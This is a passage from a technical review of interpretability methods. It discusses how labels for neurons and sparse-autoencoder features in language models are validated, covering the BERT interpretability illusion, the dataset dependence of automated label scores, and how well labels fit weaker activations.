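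The problem gets worse as the number of units grows. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) argues that reading top examples gives no statistical guarantees, and that none of the usual ways of validating features controls the share of false discoveries when thousands of features are examined. With 4,096 features, the size of the autoencoder in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the reader of random sentences would find labels for about 1,800 features even if none of the features meant anything. All of these labels would pass a check on the examples they came from, but only about 21 would pass on fresh examples.

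### Patterns too specific to be chance

A better defence of top examples is that some patterns are very unlikely to arise by chance. Chance could easily produce three sentences in ten that mention sport, but not ten in ten that contain legal citations. The next table extends the invented example to longer lists of patterns and stricter conditions. Each pattern still occurs in 5 per cent of sentences, and the figures are the chance that at least one pattern meets the condition in a random set.

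| Patterns on the list | In at least 3 of 10 | In at least 5 of 10 | In at least 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.006% | 0.000008% |
| 50 | 44% | 0.3% | 0.0004% |
| 500 | 99.7% | 3% | 0.004% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 27% | 0.04% |

The defence is largely right. A reader who considers 5,000 patterns will nearly always find one shared by three random sentences, but almost never one shared by seven. When all ten top examples share a rare and precise property, coincidence is not a plausible explanation, and the researcher has learned something about the unit's strongest activations without further testing.

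This depends on the property being rare in the corpus. If a pattern occurs in half of all sentences, ten random sentences will all contain it about 0.1 per cent of the time. With 50 such patterns on the list, the chance that all ten sentences share at least one of them rises to about 5 per cent. In a collection of court judgments, "legal terms" could easily be that common. The passages also have to be separate. Ten copies of one contract count as a single example because they share all its properties.

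Even when coincidence has been ruled out, several labels can fit the same top examples. Ten legal citations fit "legal citations", but they also fit "abbreviations followed by numbers" and "formal English". Mechanistic Validity raises the same problem for a feature labelled "deception", which might instead respond to formal language combined with negation, or to long sentences. New examples help only if they fit one candidate label but not another. If nearly every abbreviation followed by a number in the corpus is part of a legal citation, more text from that corpus will not show which of those two labels is right.

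A unit's top examples can share a clear theme even if the unit has no single meaning. Researchers have found such themes for random directions in BERT, an older language model, and the themes changed with the dataset. A label for such a unit would correctly describe the strongest examples in one corpus, including new ones, so overfitting to the first ten passages can't be the whole problem.

### Generalising from the extreme

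Suppose a unit activates on 10,000 tokens in a corpus. Its 300 strongest activations all fall on legal citations, and none of the other 9,700 do. A researcher reads the ten strongest and labels the unit "legal citations". As critics of double dipping recommend, the researcher then sets those ten aside, checks the label against the next 100 in the ranking, and finds that it fits every one.

This test is not circular, and its result is true of the strongest activations. But the label fits only 300 of the 10,000 activations, a precision of 3 per cent, so the researcher would be badly wrong to conclude that the unit detects legal citations.

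Overfitting comes from accidents in a small sample, so it shrinks as the researcher reads more examples of the same kind, and fresh ones expose it. Reading more top examples doesn't correct generalising from the extreme, because they all come from the same end of the activation range. The researcher could read all 300 of the strongest activations and become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

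The two errors also affect different claims. An overfitted label may be false even of the unit's strongest activations. In the example of the second error, the label is true of the strongest activations and wrong only about what the unit detects. That makes the second error closer to what Kriegeskorte and colleagues call selective reporting of accurate results, which new data selected in the same way does not correct.

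Sampling at random would quickly expose the error. If the researcher drew ten of the 10,000 activations at random, there would be a 74 per cent chance that none was a legal citation. Mechanistic Validity also criticises top examples for leaving out how a feature behaves at moderate activations and on borderline cases.

Counting tokens may exaggerate the failure, since a strong activation usually has more effect on the rest of the network than a weak one. Weighting tokens by their activation may be a better measure for some purposes. If the 300 citations had an average activation of 20 and the other tokens an average of 1, the citations would account for 38 per cent of the unit's total activation, which still leaves most of it unexplained. Experiments would be needed to show whether weak activations matter in a real network.

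### Four tests compared

A researcher can choose examples in four ways to test a label. The table orders them by how wrong a label can be and still pass.

| Examples used for the test | What a failure would show | What could still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The ones that produced the label | The label does not fit even the examples behind it | The pattern may be a coincidence |
| New top examples | The pattern was an accident of the first sample | The label may fit only the strongest activations |
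| New examples from the whole activation range | The label does not fit the weaker activations | The result may hold only for this corpus |
| Examples from another dataset, across the whole range | The label depends on the first corpus | A third kind of text may give another result |

Testing a label on its own examples can quickly filter out careless labels, because a label that fails even there does not describe the unit. Passing means little, however. A chance pattern from the random sentences would pass this test but nearly always fail on new top examples. "Legal citations" would pass on new top examples as well, and would fail only when tested on examples from the whole range of activations.

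For the wide claim, moving beyond the top examples helps most, but the way the researcher samples the range can change the result. If every activation has the same chance of selection, "legal citations" fits 3 per cent of the sample. Suppose instead that the researcher divides the range into ten bands of equal width and takes the same number of tokens from each. If the 300 citations fill the top five bands, the label fits half of the sample. Both figures are correct, but only 3 per cent is an estimate of precision. Neither measures recall, which also requires data on legal citations that do not activate the unit.

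Cost is one reason researchers have tested labels only on top examples. When people rate a random sample of inputs, they spend most of their time on inputs where the unit is inactive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduces this cost for neurons in image networks through importance sampling, which shows raters the informative inputs more often and then corrects the result for the uneven sampling. This cut the labelling cost about thirtyfold, and a better way of combining several people's ratings cut it about fivefold again. Together, these lowered the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720.

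Testing a label on a second dataset is the strongest check only if the researcher samples the whole range of activations there too. Top examples from the second dataset would show whether the theme holds in different text, but they would not test the label on weak activations. A researcher who can run only one more test should choose it based on the claim at issue. If the feature will be used as an alarm on new kinds of text, testing it on a new dataset may matter more than testing weak activations in the old one.

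*Mechanistic Validity* requires more than new examples: an independent method, such as an analysis of the network's weights or an experiment that changes the unit, must predict the concept before anyone looks at activations. This requirement is too strict for the claim that a unit activates on legal citations, because new text can test that claim directly. It is reasonable if the label is also meant to describe what the network uses the unit for. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw this distinction from neuroscience, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how people categorise it.

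*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines how often a feature associated with a token also affects the model's prediction of that token. It assigns each sparse-autoencoder feature in two small language models the next token that is most over-represented when the feature is active, then keeps the 150 features with the strongest association at each of four layers. Rechecking the association would have been pointless because the features were selected for it. Instead, the study removed each feature's contribution on separate text and measured whether this harmed prediction of the assigned token more than prediction of other tokens. It did for 45 per cent of the 405 features compared, against 0.5 per cent of control features with similar activity. The association was therefore informative about a feature's role, but the experiment did not confirm that role for more than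 half of the features. Some of those may have had an effect too small for the test to detect.

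## Labels and scores that change with the dataset

Neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, looked easy to label. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 164,246 questions from Quora through the model and read the ones that activated the neuron most. Three of these asked what a song meant, one each by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears.

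They then tried 58,645 passages from Wikipedia. The sentences that activated the neuron most included one about a pilot who rammed a German bomber on 15 September 1940 and one about plans for a football stadium, dated 16 June 2006. A reader would label the neuron "historical events" or "sentences that begin with a date". In sentences from novels, the top examples described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. BERT was the same in all three runs, and each set of top examples had a clear theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the theme looks like the neuron's meaning but depends on the dataset.

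### What the annotators found

To see whether neuron 221 was unusual, the researchers used four corpora with 624,712 sentences in total. BERT places a special marker token before each sentence, and they used the marker's activation vector in the final layer, which has 768 neurons, as the embedding that represents the whole sentence. They also drew directions with random weights.

| Corpus | Sentences | Some of the patterns that annotators found |
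|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | programming, school exam questions, nested quotation marks |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | military conflict, population statistics, etymology |
| Random sample of Wikipedia | 203,736 | television shows, Olympic facts, school districts |
| Novels | 198,085 | quoted speech, flirtation, very long sentences |

Each set held the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, the ten that most strongly activated a random direction, or ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators examined each set for a property that at least three of the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or just a similar length. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the set was random.

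| Type of set | Number of sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Only one did | Average sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

Top examples therefore have more in common than random sentences. But at least one annotator found a pattern in 52 per cent of the random sets, so a single annotator's impression is unreliable. Requiring two annotators to agree removed most of these chance patterns.

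The top ten sentences for a random direction, which training does not single out, shared a pattern as often as those for a neuron, and the patterns covered as many sentences. Finding a theme in a neuron's top examples is therefore almost no evidence that the neuron is a more meaningful unit than an arbitrary mixture of neurons. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) recalls a similar finding about image networks from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that looking for meaningful features does not necessarily give more meaningful pictures than looking for any features.

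The themes also changed with the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted each neuron's distinct patterns across the four corpora, merging those with the same meaning, and found an average of 2.5. An annotator could record several patterns for one set, so a neuron's count could include more than one pattern from the same corpus.

### Why one direction can have several themes

Differences between the corpora partly explain this. A simple linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which of the four corpora a sentence came from, based on its embedding. The corpora therefore occupy largely separate regions of the embedding space, and the sentences furthest along a direction in one region need not resemble those furthest along it in another. Similarly, lists of the northernmost towns in Portugal and Finland both rank towns by latitude, but the towns on the two lists have little else in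 common.

This explains why the themes differ between corpora, but not why there are themes at all. For that, Bolukbasi and colleagues point to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the ten sentences at the far end of a direction are often neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction does not track that topic. They distinguish three ways in which a network might store a concept:

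- **Global.** Sentences about the concept become steadily more common along a direction, from any starting point.
- **Dataset-level.** The same is true, but only within the region that one corpus occupies.
- **Local.** Sentences about the concept form a cluster, and no direction leads to steadily more of them.

All three can produce the same top ten sentences. If mathematics is a local concept and its cluster happens to lie at the edge of a corpus, mathematical sentences will rank highest on several directions that aren't directions for mathematics.

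The researchers used the frequency of single tokens to look for global and dataset-level concepts. They sorted a corpus by a neuron's activation, split it into five equal groups, and counted how often a token appeared in each. A token such as "can" passed the test if its count rose at every step from the weakest group to the strongest, or fell at every step. Five counts in random order would pass with probability $2/5! \approx 1.7\%$. They tested the 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus.

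Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-token pairs passed the test for a trend, far more than chance would produce. Only about 1.6 per cent rose in all four corpora or fell in all four, so a researcher who found a trend in one corpus would see the same trend in the other three only 5 to 7 per cent of the time. Still, 1.6 per cent is about 25 times the share expected if the trends in the four corpora were unrelated, so BERT does have some global directions. The tokens with consistent trends were mostly common words such as "can", "is", "was" and "that", which few readers would pick out as the theme of ten sentences.

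Trends also reversed less often between similar corpora, so a second dataset is a weak test if it closely resembles the first. When a neuron-token pair showed a trend in both Wikipedia corpora, the trend changed direction between them in only about 2 per cent of cases, compared with roughly 13 to 20 per cent for the other pairs of corpora.

Top examples are a poor way to find global directions, even where they exist. Most sentences involve several concepts, so the top ten may share one that is unrelated to the direction. A direction can also combine concepts. If it mixed ten global concepts equally, each of the top ten sentences might illustrate a different one, and the reader would see no pattern even though the direction was meaningful.

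Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether the annotators' patterns came from clusters. For each top sentence, they found the ten nearest neighbours in the corpus. They then compared the similarities between the top sentence and its neighbours with the similarities between the top sentences themselves. If the top ten sentences come from one tight cluster, the two distributions should overlap. Their locality score measures this overlap on a scale from 0 to 1.

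Directions with a pattern had an average score of 0.026, against 0.010 for those without one, a significant difference (p = 0.0004). The researchers conclude that the patterns arise primarily from local geometry. The result supports a role for clusters, but "primarily" is a strong word for it, because both averages are close to zero and, within the separate corpora, the difference was significant at the 0.05 level only for Quora and the novels. A high score could also come from either a local concept or a global one. The researchers respond that if a direction's theme changes between corpora, the theme cannot come from a global concept.

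The six annotators also contributed to the problem, because they differed widely in how readily they saw patterns. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that some patterns reflect the annotator's imagination more than the sentences.

### How far the BERT result reaches

The study is small. The 25 neuron sets are spread over four corpora, with five to eight in each, so the average of 2.5 patterns may rest on well under 25 neurons. The researchers represented sentences only by the marker token in the final layer, and other ways of using BERT might give different results. They looked at layers 2 and 7 informally and believe the illusion occurs there too. They did not test single tokens, which most labelling of neurons and features now uses.

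Later work on BERT used a method that needs no corpus. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, started from a random input and adjusted it step by step to raise one neuron's activation as far as possible. They did this for 924 neurons across BERT's twelve layers. The resulting inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, whereas the best single word in BERT's vocabulary reached 1.3. The inputs were also not close to any word. An input came near a word in meaning only when the researchers optimised it for 250 to 450 neurons together.

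This agrees with the view that single BERT neurons do not represent clear-cut concepts, but it is weaker evidence about how BERT handles real text. The optimised inputs lie in a different part of the space from actual words, so BERT would never receive them in use. A neuron that responds to a phrase or a grammatical pattern would also look meaningless when compared with single words.

Explanations also depend on the dataset in networks other than BERT and in methods that don't use top examples. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that explain a network by correlating its outputs with concepts that people marked in a "probe" dataset. Different probe datasets led to very different explanations of the same network.

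One response is to draw the top examples from many kinds of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does this with the Pile, a collection of smaller datasets. It studies neurons that promote one specific next token, which should behave more consistently than neurons in general. Each set of top examples came from at least two of the Pile's datasets. The paper notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

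The BERT results suggest that this would often happen. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of the top ten activations in two corpora, and the ranges overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the other 62 per cent, all ten top sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any of the top ten from the other, so a researcher who pooled the two would see only the theme of the corpus with the stronger activations. Mixing the data therefore helps only if the researcher also checks where the top examples came from, or ranks each kind of text separately.

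### A held-out half would probably have confirmed the label

Suppose a researcher shuffled the Quora questions, split them in half, and labelled neuron 221 "questions about the meaning of songs" from the ten questions that activated it most in one half. Critics of double dipping would want the label tested on the other half. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not run this test, but we can work out how demanding it would be.

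Each of the strongest questions is equally likely to land in either half, so in about 98 per cent of splits the ten strongest in the second half all come from the 30 strongest in the whole corpus. The test therefore only shows whether a theme in the first few questions continues through the top 30 of 164,246. Both halves also fill the same region of the embedding space, so whatever made songs prominent in one half is likely to make them prominent in the other.

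A theme might still fail the test if it came from a handful of odd sentences. In the Quora dataset, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1 per cent of questions furthest from all the others filled 48 per cent of the places in the neurons' top tens. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1 per cent of questions, and when they removed the most distant 10 per cent. This suggests that the misleading themes do not depend on a few odd sentences that a random split would expose.

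The label would then pass, and rightly so as a description of the strongest activations on Quora questions. Passing would not show that the neuron detects questions about songs in general, and the Wikipedia passages and novels are evidence against it. A random split provides new examples but keeps the peculiarities of the corpus, so we can't tell from the result which parts of the label describe the neuron and which describe Quora.

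### Scores for sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for units with a single meaning, so the labels and scores of features might be more stable than those of BERT neurons. Van der Ben and colleagues tested the scores on features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

For each model they aimed for about 250 active features and repeated the labelling and scoring while changing one thing at a time. In one experiment they changed the corpus, using the Pile, C4 (general web text), Wikipedia and GitHub code. In another they stayed with the Pile and, five times, drew ten passages at random from each feature's 100 strongest. In a third they kept the passages and only reworded the label. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they used a score called purity, which measures whether the passages that express the label also have the highest activations.

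Their main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between the features' average scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single feature's scores across conditions. If the first is 0.03 and the second is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, and a feature that scores well once will usually score well again. With the values swapped, the ICC is 0.25, and you can learn little about a feature from a single score. Estimates from real data can fall slightly below zero when a single feature's scores vary as much as scores from different features. Van der Ben and colleagues count anything below 0.5 as poor.

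| What changes | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia-160M | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus-8B | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random draw | Pythia-160M | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Random draw | Apertus-8B | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Wording of the label | Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Wording of the label | Apertus-8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

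All sixteen values for a change of corpus or draw are poor. Simulation and detection are reliable when only the wording changes, so the scorer is not answering at random. Fuzzing is unreliable even then.

Many researchers want to pick out the best-labelled features, so the study also compared the ten top-scoring features from each dataset. It divided the overlap between two lists by the overlap expected by chance, so a ratio of 1 means the lists agree no more than random ones. With about 190 features, two random lists of ten share about half a feature on average. For simulation, the ratio was 0.68 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus when the corpus changed, and 0.82 and 0.97 when the draw changed. For detection, the ratios were higher across corpora, at 4.3 and 9.2, or roughly two and four shared features out of ten. Across draws they fell to 2.1 and 1.0.

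Average scores give little sign that individual features' scores change with the dataset. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across all four corpora, and the average simulation score between 0.57 and 0.71. An average does not change when two features swap scores, so a paper that reports only averages can look reproducible even if its list of best features is mostly due to chance.

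Across the five draws, however, the average simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. With 239 features, chance variation affecting each feature separately would move the average by only about 0.02. The five averages for Apertus also closely followed those for Pythia, with the same draws highest and lowest. Something common to all the features must have differed between draws, but van der Ben and colleagues do not identify it. A shift that moves every score together lowers the ICC but leaves the ranking unchanged, so it cannot explain the near-chance overlap of the top tens.

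Small tests may account for some of the noise. Detection used ten activating and ten non-activating passages, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation of detection scores between features in the experiment with random draws. The simulation prompt specifies one number per passage, although the paper describes predictions for every token, so each correlation may be based on only a few points. Larger tests might give considerably more stable scores. The tests may also not have been fully independent of the labelling. The paper describes its test passages as held out, but for detection it defines the activating ones as the ten strongest, and the labelling model was also given the ten strongest.

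### When the labels change but the scores do not

Because van der Ben and colleagues wrote a new label for each corpus, their study also shows what happens to the labels. One feature of Apertus resembles neuron 221:

| Corpus | Label for feature 63699 | Simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Headings, titles or introductory sections | 0.68 |
| C4 | Physical properties, processes or characteristics of objects | 0.77 |
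| Wikipedia | Attribution of statements, observations or beliefs | 0.82 |
| GitHub code | Assembly language, including comments | 0.82 |

They present this feature as an example of stable scores, and the scores are stable, but the four labels have no obvious common meaning. Each label scores well in its own corpus, so a researcher with only one corpus would have had a plausible label and a good score to support it. The labels for feature 7223 in Pythia are more reassuring. They mention bacteria and disease in three corpora and computer viruses in the code corpus, which suggests a broader concept of infection.

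Feature 2208 in Pythia shows the reverse. In all five draws, the labelling model said the feature responds to algebraic equations, in almost the same words, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the label hardly changed, most of the variation in the simulation score must come from the test passages.

To measure how far labels agree in general, van der Ben and colleagues turned each label into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model and computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical lists. Labels from different corpora had an average similarity of 0.84 on Pythia and 0.82 on Apertus, which they describe as high. These values are hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated labels would score. The four labels of feature 63699 have an average similarity of 0.836. The labels of feature 4081, which range from titles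 to passive constructions to assembly language, average 0.814. An average of 0.82 or 0.84 can therefore occur even when the labels name different things in each corpus.

### Specific to one kind of text, or just noise?

A low ICC across corpora could reflect real differences between the corpora. A feature that responds to legal prose might rarely activate on computer code, so its score should differ between the two. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this explanation, and some of their data fit it. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active in any of the four corpora, 68 had no activating passage in at least one of them. The average simulation score was also lowest on code, the corpus least like the autoencoders' training text.

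They reply that the Pile and C4 are both general web text, so features should behave similarly on them, yet the scores are still unstable. This argument is sound in principle, but the published numbers support it less firmly than the paper suggests. The paper's text gives an overlap of 0.68 times chance between the Pile and C4 for both models. In the results table, the overlap is 0.68 for Pythia and 0.97 for Apertus, and these values are labelled as averages over all pairs of corpora. The ICC values in the table also combine all four corpora, so it is unclear how unstable the scores are between the Pile and C4 alone.

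The random draws are better evidence of noise. For each feature, all five came from the same 100 passages of the Pile, so a difference in the kind of text can't explain why the rankings changed. Changing the corpus also changes the sample of passages. If a new sample alone can scramble the simulation ranking, a scrambled ranking after a change of corpus is no evidence that features are specific to one kind of text. Van der Ben and colleagues also expected average scores to differ more between less similar corpora, but mostly found that they did not.

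Even if the scores are noisy, the features may still not be general. To distinguish noise from a lack of generality, an experiment has to keep the label fixed and estimate how much the result varies within one kind of text before moving to another. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) comes close to this. It uses Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple rule converts one into the other without loss. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, added paraphrases, and ran them through Google's Gemma-3-27B. The features and most of their labels came from public collections that practitioners already use.

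Karne kept features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content rather than language or style. If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on the same sentence in Serbian. The features were inactive on the Serbian versions up to four times as often as on an English rewording. They were also inactive on Cyrillic Serbian up to 1.35 times as often as on Latin Serbian, although the words were identical. Both gaps fit the idea that a label describes what a feature does in the languages and scripts the model saw most in training.

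The English rewordings provide an estimate of ordinary variation, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the larger gap. The gap's exact size is less certain because Karne selected the features for being active on English and Russian, which favours those languages in the later test. Karne therefore treats the measured gap as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets does not have this problem, because Karne did not use either form of Serbian to select features. Karne also recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was inactive there could have been active earlier.

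Across the model's layers, an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared on average 39 per cent of the features active on either, compared with 13 per cent for unrelated sentences. Many features therefore respond to meaning in both English and Russian, but less reliably than their labels imply.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports more favourable results. It relabelled features of a 70-billion-parameter model from ten activating and ten non-activating documents, then measured how well the labels predicted activity in the rest of the dataset, using a score that combines precision and recall. The distribution of scores was similar in three datasets with very different content. This is good evidence that a label written from a few documents can work within its own dataset. But because the paper relabelled the features for each dataset, the result would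 look the same even if every feature changed its theme between datasets, as neuron 221 did. Similar distributions also don't show whether the same features scored well each time.

If scores change between datasets because they are noisy, more test passages and repeated sampling will help. If the feature behaves differently in different kinds of text, more passages from the same corpus will only make the researcher more confident in a label that fails elsewhere. In that case, the label has to name the text it covers, as in "questions about songs, on Quora", until someone has tested it on the text where it will be used.

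## What a unit does outside its strongest activations

A label can fail even on the same corpus, because a unit may respond to other things at lower activations. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several unrelated meanings seem to have only one if you look only at their top examples. They considered this a weakness of their own earlier work, so in *Towards Monosemanticity* they rated how well labels fit at every level of activation.

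### Ratings at each level of activation

The researchers divided the range from zero to a unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from each. One of them, working blind, then scored features and neurons on a scale up to 14. The rubric gave points for confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, how well the activating tokens fitted it, and whether the unit made fitting tokens more likely to come next. The researcher scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, or about two and a half per unit.

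The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which means that the annotator could not guess what it represented. Intervals with strong activations fitted a feature's interpretation better than intervals with weak ones.

This rating was partly circular. Under the rubric, the annotator had to interpret the unit using activations from all the intervals and the tokens that the unit promotes, then rate how well both fitted that interpretation, so the scores are probably too high. The differences between scores are more trustworthy, because neurons went through the same procedure as features, and the weak intervals fitted worse even though they had helped to shape the interpretation. In a separate test, Claude, a language model made by the researchers' company, Anthropic, wrote a label and then predicted activations on text it had not seen, half of it drawn from across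 the intervals. Features again did better than neurons.

For a few features, a simple rule can replace the reader's judgement. One feature responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognise from the characters. Bricken and colleagues scored each string *s* by

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)},$$

which is positive when the string is more likely in Arabic script than in text at large. They then compared this score with the feature's activation.

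| Tokens | Share in Arabic script | Relative to all text |
|---|---|---|
| All training text | 0.13% | 1 |
| Feature barely active | 25% | about 190 times |
| Feature active at any level | 81% | about 620 times |
| Activation above 5 | 98% | about 750 times |

A reader who saw only activations above 5 would conclude that the feature detects Arabic script almost without error. Across all activations, the label "Arabic script" has a precision of 81 per cent, and among the weakest activations three in four tokens are not Arabic script. Arabic script is still about 190 times as common among those tokens as in ordinary text, so the weak activations are not just noise.

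Some of a label's apparent failures at weak activations occur because the rule used to test it applies the label too literally. For example, another feature responds to DNA sequences, but its rule accepts only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In a sample of examples from several activation levels, all but two of the disagreements between the feature and the rule involved DNA written in a way the rule did not allow for, such as "TGG AGT" with a space.

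Bricken and colleagues chose features that a rule could identify, which makes them easier cases than most. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied a far larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and concepts that no simple rule can recognise. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text around an activation matched the label, using roughly 1,000 activations per feature, and checked some of the ratings by hand.

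They did this for four features with straightforward meanings. Strong activations all matched their labels closely, and weaker ones matched less closely. The strongest activations of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge nearly all referred to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure activated strongly on trains, ferries and tunnels, but its weak activations included mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

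The four features are not a representative sample. Templeton and colleagues also applied the rating to randomly chosen features and neurons, and found that the features matched their labels significantly better than the neurons did. That comparison supports using features over neurons, but it does not show how far a user can trust any one label at low activations.

### Why labels fit weak activations less well

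Templeton and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the decline. They have different consequences for the label, which the next table works out.

| Possible explanation | What one would expect among the weak activations | Consequence for the label |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the strength of the activation to represent its confidence | Doubtful cases of the concept | It is right, but a weak activation means "perhaps" |
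| The feature responds most to central cases and less to related ones | Neighbouring ideas, such as other landmarks in San Francisco | It is too narrow |
| The autoencoder has not separated the features cleanly | The concept mixed with something else | It makes a muddled feature look clean |
| Other features interfere because their directions are not at right angles | Unrelated text on which another feature is strong | It names the right concept but does not predict every activation |
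| The label is slightly wrong | Text that fits a better label | It needs replacing |

When the Golden Gate Bridge feature activates weakly, it seems most likely to be responding to related ideas. It may activate on through-holes because they are distantly related to tunnels, or because of interference, and a handful of examples is too few to tell which.

Bricken and colleagues give a geometrical version of the third explanation. A learned feature may lie at a slight angle to the direction the network uses. Suppose the angle is 10 degrees. An input with value 10 on the true direction then activates the feature at 10 cos 10° = 9.8, while an unrelated input with value 10 on the direction towards which the feature leans activates it at 10 sin 10° = 1.7. If both kinds of input have similar strengths, the top examples are all about the right concept, even when the unrelated kind is a hundred times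 as common and so accounts for nearly all the feature's activations.

A small angle could therefore produce a perfect set of top examples but very poor precision. One possible remedy is an offset of −2, which would reduce the activation on the unrelated input to zero and the other only from 9.8 to 7.8. Templeton and colleagues report that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation vector much worse. They conclude that very weak activations are probably not especially meaningful.

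### Writing labels from more of the range

If weaker activations contain information that the top examples lack, a labelling model should write better labels when it sees some of them. Paulo and colleagues tested this on an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored the labels. Labels scored significantly higher when the examples came from the whole distribution of activations, or in fixed numbers from each quantile (a band holding an equal share of the activations), than when they were all top examples.

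When Paulo and colleagues raised the number of passages read from 10 to 40, each of the three scores they report went up by 0.03 or 0.04. Raising it to 60 brought no further gain.

The advantage of a wider sample depends on which passages are used to test the label. A label written from the whole range of activations should do better on passages from that range, but a label written only from the top passages might do just as well on top passages. The advantage is therefore a reason to use a wider sample when claiming that a unit detects a concept, but it has little bearing on labels meant only for the strongest activations.

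Only some studies include examples from outside a unit's strongest activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. *DECODE* (2026), a study of where automated labelling goes wrong, shows its users five examples from each of four quantiles. It notes that such examples help people inspect a pattern but don't test whether a label is specific to it. Van der Ben and colleagues (2026) still used the ten highest-activating examples.

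Examples from a unit's whole activation range can be sampled by quantile, which mostly shows what the unit usually does, or from intervals of equal width, which mostly shows what it does when strongly active. For example, suppose a unit activates on 20,000 tokens and its activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that each equal step up in strength makes an activation rarer by the same factor. The strongest activation would be about 10, and the top quarter would begin at 1.4. If a labelling model receives five examples from each quarter, at least fifteen of the twenty come from the lowest seventh of the range. If it instead receives equal numbers from 11 intervals of equal width, only one in eleven examples comes from below 0.9, where about 60 per cent of the activations lie.

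A wider sample may also show that no short label fits all of a unit's activations, for example if the strong ones are about bridges and the weak ones about machine parts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes interpreting separate ranges of a neuron's activation instead of the whole neuron, on the grounds that different concepts often occupy ranges with little overlap. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. In the invented example of the legal feature, such a description might give "legal words" a high weight and "sport" a low one, which would account for the weak activation on "goal".

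These richer descriptions can be more accurate, but like labels that join two patterns with "or", they can also fit coincidences more easily. Testing them on new examples is therefore even more important than it is for a single phrase.

### Inputs that fit the label but leave the unit silent

Sampling the whole activation range can't reveal poor recall, because every example in the sample activates the unit. Researchers have to start from inputs that fit the label and check whether they activate the unit.

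Bricken and colleagues could do this for Arabic script because they had a rule for identifying it. In a random sample, the feature did not activate on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different Arabic-script feature was active on exactly those instances. The tokeniser also splits some Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature usually activates only on the second, while another feature covers the first. "Arabic script" is therefore a good label for what the feature responds to, but the network's response to Arabic script is spread over several features.

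They also measured how closely each feature's activation followed its rule, using a correlation that falls when either precision or recall is poor.

| Feature | Correlation with its rule |
|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 |
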